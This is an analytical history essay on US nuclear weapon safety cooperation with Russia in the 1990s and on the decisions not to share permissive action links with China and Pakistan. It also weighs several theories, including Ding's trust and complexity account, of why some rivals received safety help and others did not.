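Storage containers for plutonium cores, known as pits, were harder because engineers at Sandia needed to know roughly how large the Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off to design a container that would survive a crash or a fire with one inside. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project, remembers these as delicate issues. He credits Rady Ilkaev, from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, with working out which questions mattered and dismissing the others. In December 1992 Ilkaev's delegation came to Sandia to review the specifications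 and the first impact and fire tests.

In both the container project and the French talks, the Americans needed to know something about the weapons they were helping to protect. The Russians could limit what they shared to a few numbers, because a container designer needs to know a pit's outside dimensions but not why its designers chose them.

### From workshops to an agreement

During the same trip, the Russians visited the Los Alamos laboratory and asked for a side meeting about dismantling warheads. They said the work was going to plan, but some problems might slow it down and cooperation might help. Paul White of Los Alamos thought this was an unprecedented opportunity and reported it to Washington, but he received no answer.

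The laboratories went ahead without one. Roger Hagengruber, a vice president at Sandia, set up a $1 million account from the weapons budget to start joint projects, and the State Department approved joint seminars. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg. By the end of September, 40 small projects worth $500,000 in total were under way, and the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists. Rodion Voznyuk, of the Snezhinsk laboratory, recalls that the workshops also showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

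The Russians presented a draft agreement in October 1993, and ministers signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in December 1994. It came into force the following June. The two countries divided the work among three groups, each with an American and a Russian chair. Sandia and VNIIA, a Moscow institute that did similar work, led the group on protecting warheads from the outside during storage and transport. German Smirnov, the group's Russian chair, says these were the least sensitive issues, which made it easier to move forward.

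Work on dismantling warheads, the subject that had led to the agreement, moved much more slowly. The first formal exchange was at a workshop in Sarov in June 2000. "Nuclear weapons stink when taken apart," a Russian engineer told the audience, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. American specialists from Livermore presented a way to remove high explosive stuck to other warhead parts by dissolving it in dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent. The Russians said the United States had "given us a gift". The Americans could explain the solvent without explaining how the rest of a warhead worked, and Russian engineers could try it on their own weapons in private.

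The Americans went home from Sarov confident that Russian dismantling procedures were as rigorous as their own. John Ruminer, who led the delegation, noticed that the paperwork was just as onerous.

### TOBOS

The most ambitious joint project was a system for monitoring warheads in their containers. Warheads spend most of their lives in storage and occasionally travel by road or rail. A guard can see a container but may not know, for example, that someone has opened it or that it is getting hot. Sensors can detect this, so they help protect against accidents and against theft by insiders, whom a fence does not stop.

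Russian weapon institutes and commercial companies developed such a system, called AMIS, under the exchange. Sandia had a comparable American system, called T-1. The laboratory then sent a T-1 to VNIIA for testing, and VNIIA sent an AMIS to Sandia. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA says the tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job. Each side let the other's engineers handle complete equipment, which went well beyond negative guidance.

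The next step was TOBOS, a Russian acronym for "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". It aimed to move AMIS from the laboratory to the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian Defence Ministry that looks after nuclear weapons. Russian specialists tested versions for storage sites, trucks and trains at a ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg. Sviridov thinks it was the only project under the exchange in which both countries' weapons laboratories and military agencies all took an active part. After TOBOS ended, the ministry began using some of the technologies at its own facilities.

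The project's equipment stayed outside the warhead. The engineers had to agree on what a sensor should detect and how it should raise an alarm, but they did not have to exchange the circuits of a weapon or its lock. The tests took place at a research centre, so the Americans did not need access to a working weapons store. When Arkady Brish, a veteran VNIIA designer, lectured at Sandia some years earlier, Mikhailov had told him to explain broad approaches but not the details. TOBOS followed a similar division, though details of the monitoring equipment could be shared. The American Energy Department's public catalogue lists a Sandia conference paper, *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004), and a VNIIA one, *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005).

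Russia could not simply have bought the American system. Monitoring equipment has to fit particular containers, vehicles and buildings, and the Russian military was not going to describe all of these to the American engineers who understood the electronics best. American electronics beside the warheads would also have raised the same problem of trust as an American-made lock, because a device that reports on a container could also report where it is. A Russian system avoided both problems, and the swap with Sandia gave its designers a working American system for comparison.

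VNIIA's staff already had the tacit knowledge to build sensors and weapon electronics, so they could learn from American experience without being taught from the beginning. A state with a weaker nuclear industry would have needed much more detailed help, and the Americans would have found it harder to limit their assistance to the container.

### How much depended on the Soviet collapse

The exchange would probably not have reached this scale if the Soviet Union had survived. Its collapse scattered the warheads, which gave both governments an urgent practical problem, and left the Russian laboratories short of money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admits that curiosity and material interest first motivated his institute, and that even modest contracts were a great help. Olga Vorontsova, of the Sarov laboratory, says that terrorism by an insider had been unthinkable in the Soviet Union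 but was now a threat.

Voznyuk says Russian scientists mostly wanted to talk to their American colleagues face to face, and disagrees that money was the main reason for cooperating. Ilkaev traces Russian interest in technical safety measures to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, after which most weapon specialists no longer thought rules and discipline were enough. He says the United States was ahead in this technology and the Russians wanted to learn about it. Chernobyl and the Joint Verification Experiment both happened before the Soviet Union collapsed.

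These recollections call for some caution because Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the contacts began, gathered them between 2012 and 2015 from people who had built the programme and were proud of it. They may also understate the opposition. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister, says persuading the Russian government was not a major problem, but Vladimir Rogachev, who signed the first contract for the Sarov laboratory, remembers that some Russian agencies balked. David Nokes of Sandia says the American bureaucracy was geared to preventing collaboration with the Russians.

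Most likely, both sides learned from the 1988 experiment how to work together while protecting their secrets, and the Soviet collapse then gave them the reason and the money to do so regularly. A confident Soviet government might have accepted a filter on a cable, but it probably would not have let American laboratories pay its weapon scientists.

### Critics and the end of the cooperation

American critics objected that if the United States paid to protect Russian warheads, Russia could spend the money it saved on new weapons. Russia was developing a new long-range missile, the Topol-M, during the same years.

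The argument works only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the protection itself. Vorontsova says Russia was supposed to help fund the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange but could not afford to in the 1990s, although her laboratory paid for some projects. This suggests that without American money much of the work would have come later or not at all. The armoured blankets and railcars were also hard to use for anything else. But nobody can know what the Russian government would have cut if forced to choose, and warhead security might have been one of the last things.

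Support for the laboratories is harder to defend against the critics. Hagengruber openly wanted to help Russian weapon scientists keep their institutions and jobs, and Sandia spent at least 80 per cent of the government funding for the work in Russia. Ryabev says joint research in basic physics had a positive effect on the Russians who looked after the country's weapons. The Americans accepted this partly because unemployed weapon designers might have sold their skills to another state. In effect, they were helping Russia remain a competent nuclear power because they believed an incompetent one would be more dangerous.

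Funding for the cooperation and the list of permitted topics were both shrinking by the start of the 2003 financial year, Freedman recalls. The two sides disagreed about liability, and the Russians wanted a more formal agreement between the governments for the scientific projects. They also still resented not receiving powerful computers, which they had believed Washington would provide but the State and Commerce Departments never allowed. Annual meetings at which experts presented papers eventually replaced the contracts.

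The participants explain the decline differently. Hagengruber blames the Energy Department's growing involvement, and companies and former officials who exploited the programme for profit. He says this made the Russian security service suspicious of "nuclear tourism". Barmakov says that his institute became more interested in the science as its finances recovered, but that by the early 2000s contact with the American laboratories was slowing down. His account shows how Russia's recovery removed one reason for accepting help on unequal terms.

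The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange had ended by 2007. Nunn-Lugar lasted longer, but in 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form. At the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material inside the country.

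## Why did the United States not give weapon locks to China and Pakistan?

China asked the United States for help with weapon locks in the early 1980s, about ten years before American engineers began working in Russian laboratories. American officials refused. After 2001 they considered offering locks to Pakistan and decided against it. Both countries did get American help with guarding nuclear material, but not with the warheads themselves.

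### A request from the Chinese test site

Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had helped create the PAL, brought the Chinese request to Washington. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the contact to a dinner in January 1979, where Agnew sat with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

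Agnew was then invited to China. He would go only if he could see Lop Nur, China's remote nuclear test site, and in about 1982 he became the first Western visitor there. He had left Los Alamos by then and said he came as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels, took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse, and said little when his hosts asked about American weapons. He also took home their request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

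The NPT was a weak legal reason to refuse. The 1968 treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, but it counts any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear power. China had done so in 1964, so this rule did not bar helping China. The treaty also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, but a lock is neither. The Atomic Energy Act, which keeps warhead design secret, would have given the officials better grounds for refusing.

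### After Tiananmen

In June 1989 the Chinese leadership sent the army to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and one senior general refused to lead his troops into the city. The same army guarded China's nuclear weapons. If its commanders had split, nobody outside China could have known who would control the warheads, or whether anything except orders would have stopped them from using one.

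A year later five Americans toured Lop Nur and several of China's weapon laboratories. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged most of these contacts and had invited John Hopkins, the head of the Los Alamos weapons programme. Hecker writes that only Hopkins and his wife Adele, a chemist, were full-fledged weapon scientists. The other three had links to American foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew it.

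One of them was Danny Stillman, who told an American court that he had led the intelligence division at Los Alamos from 1978 to 1992 (Stillman 2001, *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman*). He made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999, according to Coll (2001), *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs*. He saw nearly all of the country's secret nuclear weapon facilities, took photographs, and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists who worked at them.

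Anyone in China who suspected that the visits served American intelligence was therefore right. The visits continued because the Chinese welcomed Stillman's attention "for their own reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Hecker thinks the Chinese mainly wanted to see how American laboratories worked, since knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful for much longer than any particular secret. They may also have wanted to help deter an attack by showing the Americans that Chinese weapons were real and the people behind them competent.

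### What the Los Alamos scientists found

In February 1994 General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's military research administration, visited the three American weapon laboratories with Hu Side of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs Chinese warheads. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 tour of Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China in March to find out whether its nuclear complex had the same disorder he had just seen in Russia's.

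It did not, at least not for the same reasons. He found no sign of the turmoil he had expected, but nuclear safety and security practices at a civilian institute in Beijing were lax or nonexistent. He blamed years of isolation and a lack of expertise.

In May he and his colleagues set out what they knew in a paper for the Energy Department. They thought Chinese designers had put reliability first and relied on careful handling to prevent accidents. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive high explosive and one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off at any single point. The paper's only information on locks was a guess that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

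That October Hu received a Los Alamos delegation at Mianyang, the main weapon research centre in south-western China. The Chinese said they needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban, to make their weapons safer. They carried out one that same week, and the Americans learned of it only later. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since written that this test demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead, which later enabled China to build missiles with several warheads each. A test in July 1996 did show that insensitive explosive worked in a Chinese device. So the safety argument was partly true, but American officials would have had reason to suspect that it also hid modernisation.

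### How Washington narrowed the programme

Hecker recommended four areas for cooperation: scientific research, defence conversion, non-proliferation and the safety of nuclear weapons. He reported that his hosts were particularly interested in building safety and security into the weapons themselves. The written list they gave him covered lasers, computing, environmental research and safeguards for nuclear material, among other things, but did not mention weapon safety. Perhaps the Chinese scientists were willing to discuss it over dinner but not to put it in writing.

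The State Department approved contacts between the laboratories in July 1994 but limited the first projects to non-proliferation and safeguards. A group from six government bodies oversaw all the scientists' work. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the weapon programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. They had more reason to worry after a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are used to make highly enriched uranium, in 1995, though the National Security Archive (2004) suggests that Beijing may not have been able to control the firm.

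The resulting programme was useful but modest. The two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how a nuclear site could combine door locks, sensors and careful accounting into one system. According to Jeffrey Ding, the Americans shared personnel reliability practices as well as physical protection. Personnel reliability means checking that the people who handle nuclear weapons or material are trustworthy and in a fit state to do so. American scientists could explain both subjects without describing a warhead.

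They could not do the same with a modern PAL. Some American officials also feared that Chinese engineers who understood American locks would learn to defeat them. That danger seems small, because China could have used such knowledge only if it obtained an American weapon, and the United States withdrew its last nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. A better reason for caution was that a modern lock is built into the warhead's circuits.

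The two sides may also have misunderstood each other about what a PAL was, since the name covers simple locks as well as Category F ones. American officials refused as if the Chinese wanted secret warhead technology. But an arsenal that relied on careful handling could have gained a good deal from simple coded switches, which John McNaughton had described in public in 1962. Neither Agnew's story nor the Los Alamos paper makes clear which kind the Chinese wanted. If the Americans had asked, they might have found something they were allowed to discuss.

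The scientists hoped to address weapon safety eventually. They planned to build trust through work on waste, the environment and verifying a test ban, and then turn to more sensitive subjects, but they never had the chance.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents that described the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead, in detail. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The committee issued the classified version in January 1999 and the public one on 25 May.

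Less than a week after the report appeared, the Chinese cabinet responded with a demonstration for the cameras in which a professional web surfer downloaded technical details of American warheads from an American website (Laris 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*).

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the Director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that contact between American and Chinese laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control. Scholars at Stanford University judged several of the Cox Report's conclusions unwarranted.

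The exchange programme was an unlikely source of the alleged leak, because the informant brought his documents in 1995, before the programme's first workshop. The earlier visits are harder to rule out by date, but Hecker says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and held him in solitary confinement. It never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

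The programme still ended. Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese, and China then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

Hu Side later explained that the report also did harm in China, where the public had known little about the weapon programme. Many people now believed that its celebrated pioneers had depended on stolen secrets, and even friends and relatives seemed to believe it. General Qian would agree to resume the exchange only if the American government stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapon agency, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get this statement, but officials would agree only that the cooperation had been legal, not that it had been beneficial.

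### Where Ding and Hecker differ

Ding sets the Chinese case in the years 1990 to 1999 and places the fear of losing control after Tiananmen near the start. But Hecker places Agnew's request several years before Tiananmen, so Chinese weapon scientists must have been interested in locks before the protests, which may have given them a reason to ask again. Ding also says American nuclear weapon scientists made the nine trips of the 1990s, whereas Coll says Stillman alone made them. Coll's account makes the exchange look more like a long intelligence assignment that the Chinese tolerated than a meeting of engineers.

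Ding and Hecker also stress different obstacles. Ding emphasises tacit knowledge and the trust needed to share it. Hecker thinks that trust was growing among the scientists until officials in Washington stopped it. The accounts are fairly compatible, because the scientists needed officials' permission to discuss warhead circuits, however well they got on. But Hecker proposed the programme and still regrets its loss, so he is likely to put more weight on the bureaucracy than on the risks officials saw.

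### Cooperation after 1999

Official cooperation resumed on a smaller scale, mostly with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, and it opened in 2016. The Chinese weapon scientists mostly did not take part, and China told its specialists not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

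Researchers outside government were able to do more. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on dangers such as terrorism with nuclear or radioactive material. Some of those experts came from the Beijing institute that does theoretical work on Chinese warheads.

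Hecker gives inconsistent accounts of how much of this reached China's weapon sites. At one point he says that nobody can be sure, because the Americans lost their direct connection after the Cox Report. Elsewhere he says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapon laboratories could learn from their civilian colleagues. This is plausible, but no American could check it.

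By 2026 official engagement on nuclear security had broken down again. On 28 and 29 July, American and Chinese experts met at the training centre for an unofficial dialogue that has taken place several times since 2018. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ran it with two Chinese bodies. NTI (2026) attributes the loss of the official channel to strategic competition. American politics made the channel unlikely to reopen. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accused the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

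### Pakistan, the coup and 11 September

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after its rival India did. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government. A few months later his government created a National Command Authority to control the weapons, with a military staff, the Strategic Plans Division, to manage them day to day. This was more organised than what had existed before, but the army that designed it had just taken power by force.

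American officials had worried about Pakistan's nuclear weapons before the September 2001 attacks, which made the danger seem immediate. Musharraf sided with the United States against the Taliban, whom Pakistan had supported, and nobody knew whether all of his officers would accept the decision. That autumn it emerged that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan a few weeks before the attacks.

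President George W. Bush's administration started a secret programme to help Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons and material. David Sanger and William Broad described it in *The New York Times* in November 2007, when it had cost almost $100 million. The money paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material. Pakistani staff trained in the United States, and Pakistan was building its own training centre with American help. The newspaper had known about the programme for more than three years but held the story back because the White House argued that publishing it could damage the work.

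Pakistan accepted the equipment but often would not show the Americans where or how it was using it, because that could have revealed where the weapons were. American officials therefore had to judge the results largely from Pakistani assurances. A fence could work without American inspection, but officials who could not visit had little idea whether it had been put in the right place.

### The kill switch

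The Bush administration debated whether to offer Pakistan the weapon locks known as permissive action links. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured the offer because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable in the world. Other officials feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Sanger and Broad reported that the same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing locks with China.

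The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. Any lock has to be able to stop a weapon from working, so Pakistan needed to be very sure who else could trigger it. The fear was reasonable, because the United States had an obvious interest in being able to disable a warhead if extremists seized it or if Pakistan was about to use it against India. Many Pakistani officers already believed that the whole aid programme was a way to find the arsenal and, if necessary, put it out of action.

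The United States could have tried to reassure Pakistan by letting Pakistani engineers take the lock apart. But the engineers would then have learned how it worked, which was what American opponents of sharing feared. Even a full inspection might not have reassured Pakistan, because a hidden function in a microchip is very hard to find.

Fitting the lock raised a similar problem for Pakistan. American engineers asked for details of the warhead's design, but Pakistan would not give them because its officers thought such details would help the Americans disable the weapons. For both governments, the obvious way to reassure the other was to reveal the information they most wanted to keep secret.

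The Americans could still have described the principle and left Pakistani engineers to build their own device, as they had done with the Soviet Union. Pakistan seems to have done roughly this on its own. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, said in 2006 that Pakistan's controls included the equivalent of PALs and of the two-man rule. No outsider has confirmed how well they work.

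### Would a lock have broken the treaty?

Sanger and Broad reported that the United States ultimately decided against sharing because of legal restrictions. These included American secrecy law, which Congress could have changed, and Article I of the NPT, which the United States could not change alone.

The nuclear powers promise in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, despite having nuclear weapons, because it first tested one in 1998 and the cut-off was 1967. The promise binds the United States even though Pakistan has never signed the treaty.

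Opponents of sharing could read "in any way" very broadly. Pakistan was still building warheads, so an American who helped design a lock into the next one would arguably be helping to make it. There was also a political objection, that states which had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty might ask why one that had refused to sign was getting expert help with its bombs.

The reply is that Article I exists to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, and Pakistan already had them. A lock only makes a bomb harder to use without permission. It does not make the bomb more powerful or help anyone produce the material for it. If any help with a nuclear arsenal breaks the treaty, then the fences and night-vision goggles broke it too, yet American lawyers evidently accepted those.

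Both readings of the treaty are defensible, and which one is right probably depends on the lock. A combination lock that Pakistani soldiers put over a socket is much like a fence, and it is hard to see how it would help anyone make a bomb. A Category F lock would require American engineers to work on the design of the warhead, which could well count as helping to make it. No court has ruled on this. The Energy Department had cited the same treaty to refuse China, where it hardly applied, so American officials may sometimes have cited the law when their real objection was to sharing the technology at all.

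### What nobody outside knows

The public still does not know whether Chinese weapons have coded locks. There is little evidence for the Los Alamos guess about Russian help. Russian and Chinese weapon laboratories have worked together since 1992, but Hecker found in Russian open sources that they had mostly pursued science relevant to weapons and paid much less attention to safety and security. China could also have developed locks alone, since its engineers were certainly capable of making a simple one.

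The question matters more than it did in the 1990s. China traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, as the Soviet Union had done with its tactical weapons. It may now have as many as 600 warheads, and Hecker writes that it is moving towards a larger, more ready force. Submarines on patrol have to carry their warheads, so China cannot keep those in storage on land.

The best American evidence about Chinese controls in the 1990s may be in Stillman's notes. He wrote a book from them, but the CIA objected to about 15 per cent of the manuscript.

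## What explains why some rivals were helped and others were not?

Friendly relations alone do not explain which states the United States helped. It described its weapon locks to the Soviet Union two months after the Cuban missile crisis, but refused to give locks to Pakistan while Pakistan was helping it against the Taliban.

The older explanation is based on what the giving state stands to gain and lose. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 theory emphasizes the complexity of the device. A simple device can be shared as an idea, in a speech for example, but sharing a complex one requires engineers who already trust each other.

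### Gains and losses for the giving state

The cost-benefit argument comes down to an inequality. A state should share a safety device when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > S + E + D

p₀ is the chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion in the rival's arsenal without help, and p₁ is the chance with help. L is the loss the giving state would suffer from such an explosion. S is the harm from exposing secrets, E the harm from encouraging new nuclear states, and D the political damage at home.

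Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lock cuts the chance of an unintended explosion over ten years from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that one explosion in twenty would start a war that killed 20 million people in the giving state. L is then a million expected deaths per explosion, and the lock prevents 10,000 expected deaths in the giving state. If the rival's missiles could not reach the giving state, L would be much smaller, and the harm from a minor leak of secrets might outweigh the benefit. On this argument, a state has most reason to help the rivals that could do it the most harm.

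That fits the Soviet case. The political scientist Dan Caldwell thought Kennedy's officials believed that firm civilian control over Soviet weapons served both countries. His 1987 article in *Survival* is quoted at length in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), a study by four American officers on a fellowship at Harvard. Sharing also had few drawbacks. The Americans were sharing only an idea, and the Soviet Union had had the bomb since 1949, so nobody could say they were rewarding a new nuclear power.

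In 1965 a government committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices and with something that censors deleted from the published text. The deleted item may have been PALs, since one member told Caldwell that the committee had discussed giving them to other nuclear states. Caldwell's list of countries does not include China, which had exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

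In the 1990s much of the argument was about whether helping states make their nuclear weapons safer would encourage proliferation. In *Safety, Security, and Stability*, a paper from the Air Force's staff college, Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995) asked whether it was hypocritical to preach non-proliferation and then help the states that ignored it. They decided that a catastrophic accident or a stolen weapon would be worse than hypocrisy. Frketic and colleagues argued that the encouragement was small, because a government commits huge resources to a bomb long before anyone offers to make it safer. This is convincing about the state that gets the help, but less so about a state that is still deciding whether to build a bomb and can see that others who built one received expert help.

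Frketic and colleagues also point to the risk of bad reactions from third countries, which the inequality leaves out. Helping Pakistan would affect American relations with India, and helping North Korea might seem like a hostile act to Japan and South Korea.

Steven Miller, a specialist in international security at Harvard, argued in 1993 that sharing nuclear weapon technology with Pakistan or any later nuclear state would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if safety were the only motive. Frketic and colleagues read the treaty more loosely because, in their view, a lock does not help anyone acquire a weapon. If Miller was right, the United States could not lawfully have given Pakistan a lock, however large the benefit.

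### A formula that fits everything

The inequality fits all four rivals if we read it generously. The Soviet Union and Russia could destroy the United States, so L was enormous. China had only a few missiles that could reach America, while fear of Chinese spying made S and D look large. Helping Pakistan would have exposed secrets and rewarded a state that had defied the treaty.

This is not strong evidence for the argument, because nobody had measured any of these quantities. *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (Feaver, 1992) proposed reasoning from general factors because reliable data on how new nuclear states control their weapons were scarce. If American officials did not know how well Pakistan guarded its warheads, they could not know how much a lock would help. Opponents of sharing could always say the secrets were too valuable, and scholars explaining the refusal afterwards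 can say the same.

A better test is to look at what happened when the benefit or political difficulty of helping changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* gives three reasons why interest in helping the two countries grew after September 2001. Terrorists seemed more likely to get hold of a Pakistani weapon, the American military was forging new relationships with both states, and in 2002 tension over Kashmir threatened to bring them closer to nuclear war. Helping had therefore become more beneficial and probably less politically difficult. Washington paid for fences and helicopters but still did not provide locks, so the obstacle seems to have been something about the locks themselves.

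### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Emerson Niou, another political scientist, formally modeled the giving state's choice in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996). They start from a side effect of the non-proliferation rules. Denying a state critical materials makes any weapons it still builds more likely to be unsafe.

The players are the United States and a state that is acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States has three options:

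- **Condemn:** uphold the rules and hope that the state gives up its weapons.
- **Strike:** attack, so that the state cannot join the nuclear club.
- **Assist:** accept that the state has the bomb and help to make it safe.

Feaver and Niou conclude that the right option depends on three factors. The first is whether the United States is a purist or a pragmatist about proliferation. The second is what the other state is like, including its size, how friendly it is and how much risk it will accept. The third is which stage the state has reached: it has no weapon yet, has one but hasn't started deploying it, is deploying it, or has fully deployed it.

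The stage of a rival's weapons program matters because a strike is less dangerous before the rival has a usable weapon, and an offer of locks at that point might look like permission to continue. Once the weapons are in the field, a strike could provoke the explosion it was meant to prevent, and condemnation is unlikely to make the rival give them up.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case, using a signalling game, in which each player has private information and tries to judge the other from what it does. North Korea does not know whether the United States is the type that would really attack, and the United States does not know whether North Korea is the type that would really deploy. The two most important outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing course alone. North Korea tries to push the game towards the one in which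 the United States never attacks, whatever its type, while the United States pushes for the one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever its type. An early American offer of locks would probably weaken the American position, since it would suggest that Washington had stopped trying to prevent deployment.

The model easily explains the Soviet case. In 1962 the Soviet Union was a large enemy with deployed weapons, so the United States could not safely attack it or hope to persuade it to disarm. But China in 1994 was also too large to attack safely and had a long-established arsenal, yet the United States refused it locks. The model also treats assistance as a single choice, whereas American officials gave China and Pakistan some kinds of help and refused others.

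### Ding's theory

Ding argues that whether a state can share a safety technology with a rival depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides' engineers trust each other. A rival's engineers can work out a simple technology from the basic idea, so sharing it requires little trust. For a complex technology, they also need tacit knowledge from people who have already built it. Those people have to answer questions that come close to weapon design, and the receiving state has to show them something of its own weapons. Neither side will do this for long unless it trusts the other.

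The two factors give a two-by-two table:

| | Little trust between the engineers | Strong trust between the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Shared as an idea: Soviet Union, early 1960s | Sharing expected, but none of the four rivals belongs here |
| **Complex technology** | Locks not shared: China in the 1990s, Pakistan after 2001 | Shared through joint work: Russia in the 1990s |

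In the early 1960s the locks were simple enough for John McNaughton to explain in a public speech. By the 1990s the most advanced American locks were part of the warhead's circuits. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, on the command and control of smaller nuclear arsenals, describes the modern lock as integral to the warhead's design, which supports this part of the theory. American and Russian engineers had built up trust since measuring each other's explosions in 1988, so they could work together on complicated monitoring systems. The Americans had no such relationship with Chinese or Pakistani warhead engineers.

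Including allies would supply the missing case, in which the countries trusted each other but the recipient did not want the technology. Frketic and colleagues cite strong evidence that the United States demonstrated its nuclear weapon locks to Britain, whose weapon scientists already had access to American design information. Trust made the locks easy to offer, but Britain decided not to adopt them.

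The most useful evidence for the theory is how talks broke down, because the theory predicts this as well as whether a state got help. If Ding is right, talks about complex devices should fail when one side needs to learn about the other's weapon. This is roughly what happened with Pakistan. The Americans asked about the warhead's design so that they could fit a lock, and the Pakistanis refused to tell them. A theory based only on what the Americans stood to gain or lose would not predict that the Pakistanis would be the ones to refuse.

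### How much can four cases show?

Four cases are very few for a theory with two factors, especially when China and Pakistan have the same combination of those factors. Replacing "trust" with "Russia was weak and wanted the money" would give the same results. The United States is also the giving state in every case. Ding can fairly reply that this helps the comparison, because American secrecy law and institutions were broadly similar in all four cases and so are unlikely to explain the different outcomes. But we still don't know whether the theory would hold for another giving state. Los Alamos scientists guessed in 1994 that Russia might have helped China with locks. If it did, a Russian account of that help would be a very good test, but nobody has published one.

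Timing is a more serious problem, because the only case that clearly involved simple locks is also the earliest. Between the 1960s and the 2000s the locks became more complex, but the Cold War also ended, Congress became more suspicious of China, and the NPT came into force. Any of these changes could explain why the United States was more willing to talk about locks in 1962 than in 2002.

Ding's best reply draws on differences within the later cases. In the 1990s the Americans showed Chinese officials how to guard nuclear sites and check that staff were trustworthy, but did not give them weapon locks. After 2001 they did much the same for Pakistan. The politics were the same for both kinds of help, so politics alone cannot explain why officials approved the security advice and refused the locks.

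This reply counts against a purely political explanation, but a fence differs from a lock in more than complexity. A fence stands outside the warhead and reveals nothing secret about the weapon, so secrecy could explain the pattern equally well. The monitoring system that the Americans and Russians worked on together was complicated, but it too stayed outside the warhead. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the Americans did not trust the rival's engineers and the device was either simple but secret or complicated but not secret.

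The Chinese request of the early 1980s comes closest to such a test, and it is awkward for Ding's theory. Harold Agnew relayed the request years before the period that Ding studies, and the Energy Department refused it. At the time, many American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which officials could have described as freely as McNaughton had. If the Chinese wanted mechanical locks, the United States refused to share a simple technology, which should spread easily according to the theory. If they wanted the newest locks, the refusal fits the theory. Nobody has established which they wanted, and finding out would test the theory better than another case of the kind it already explains.

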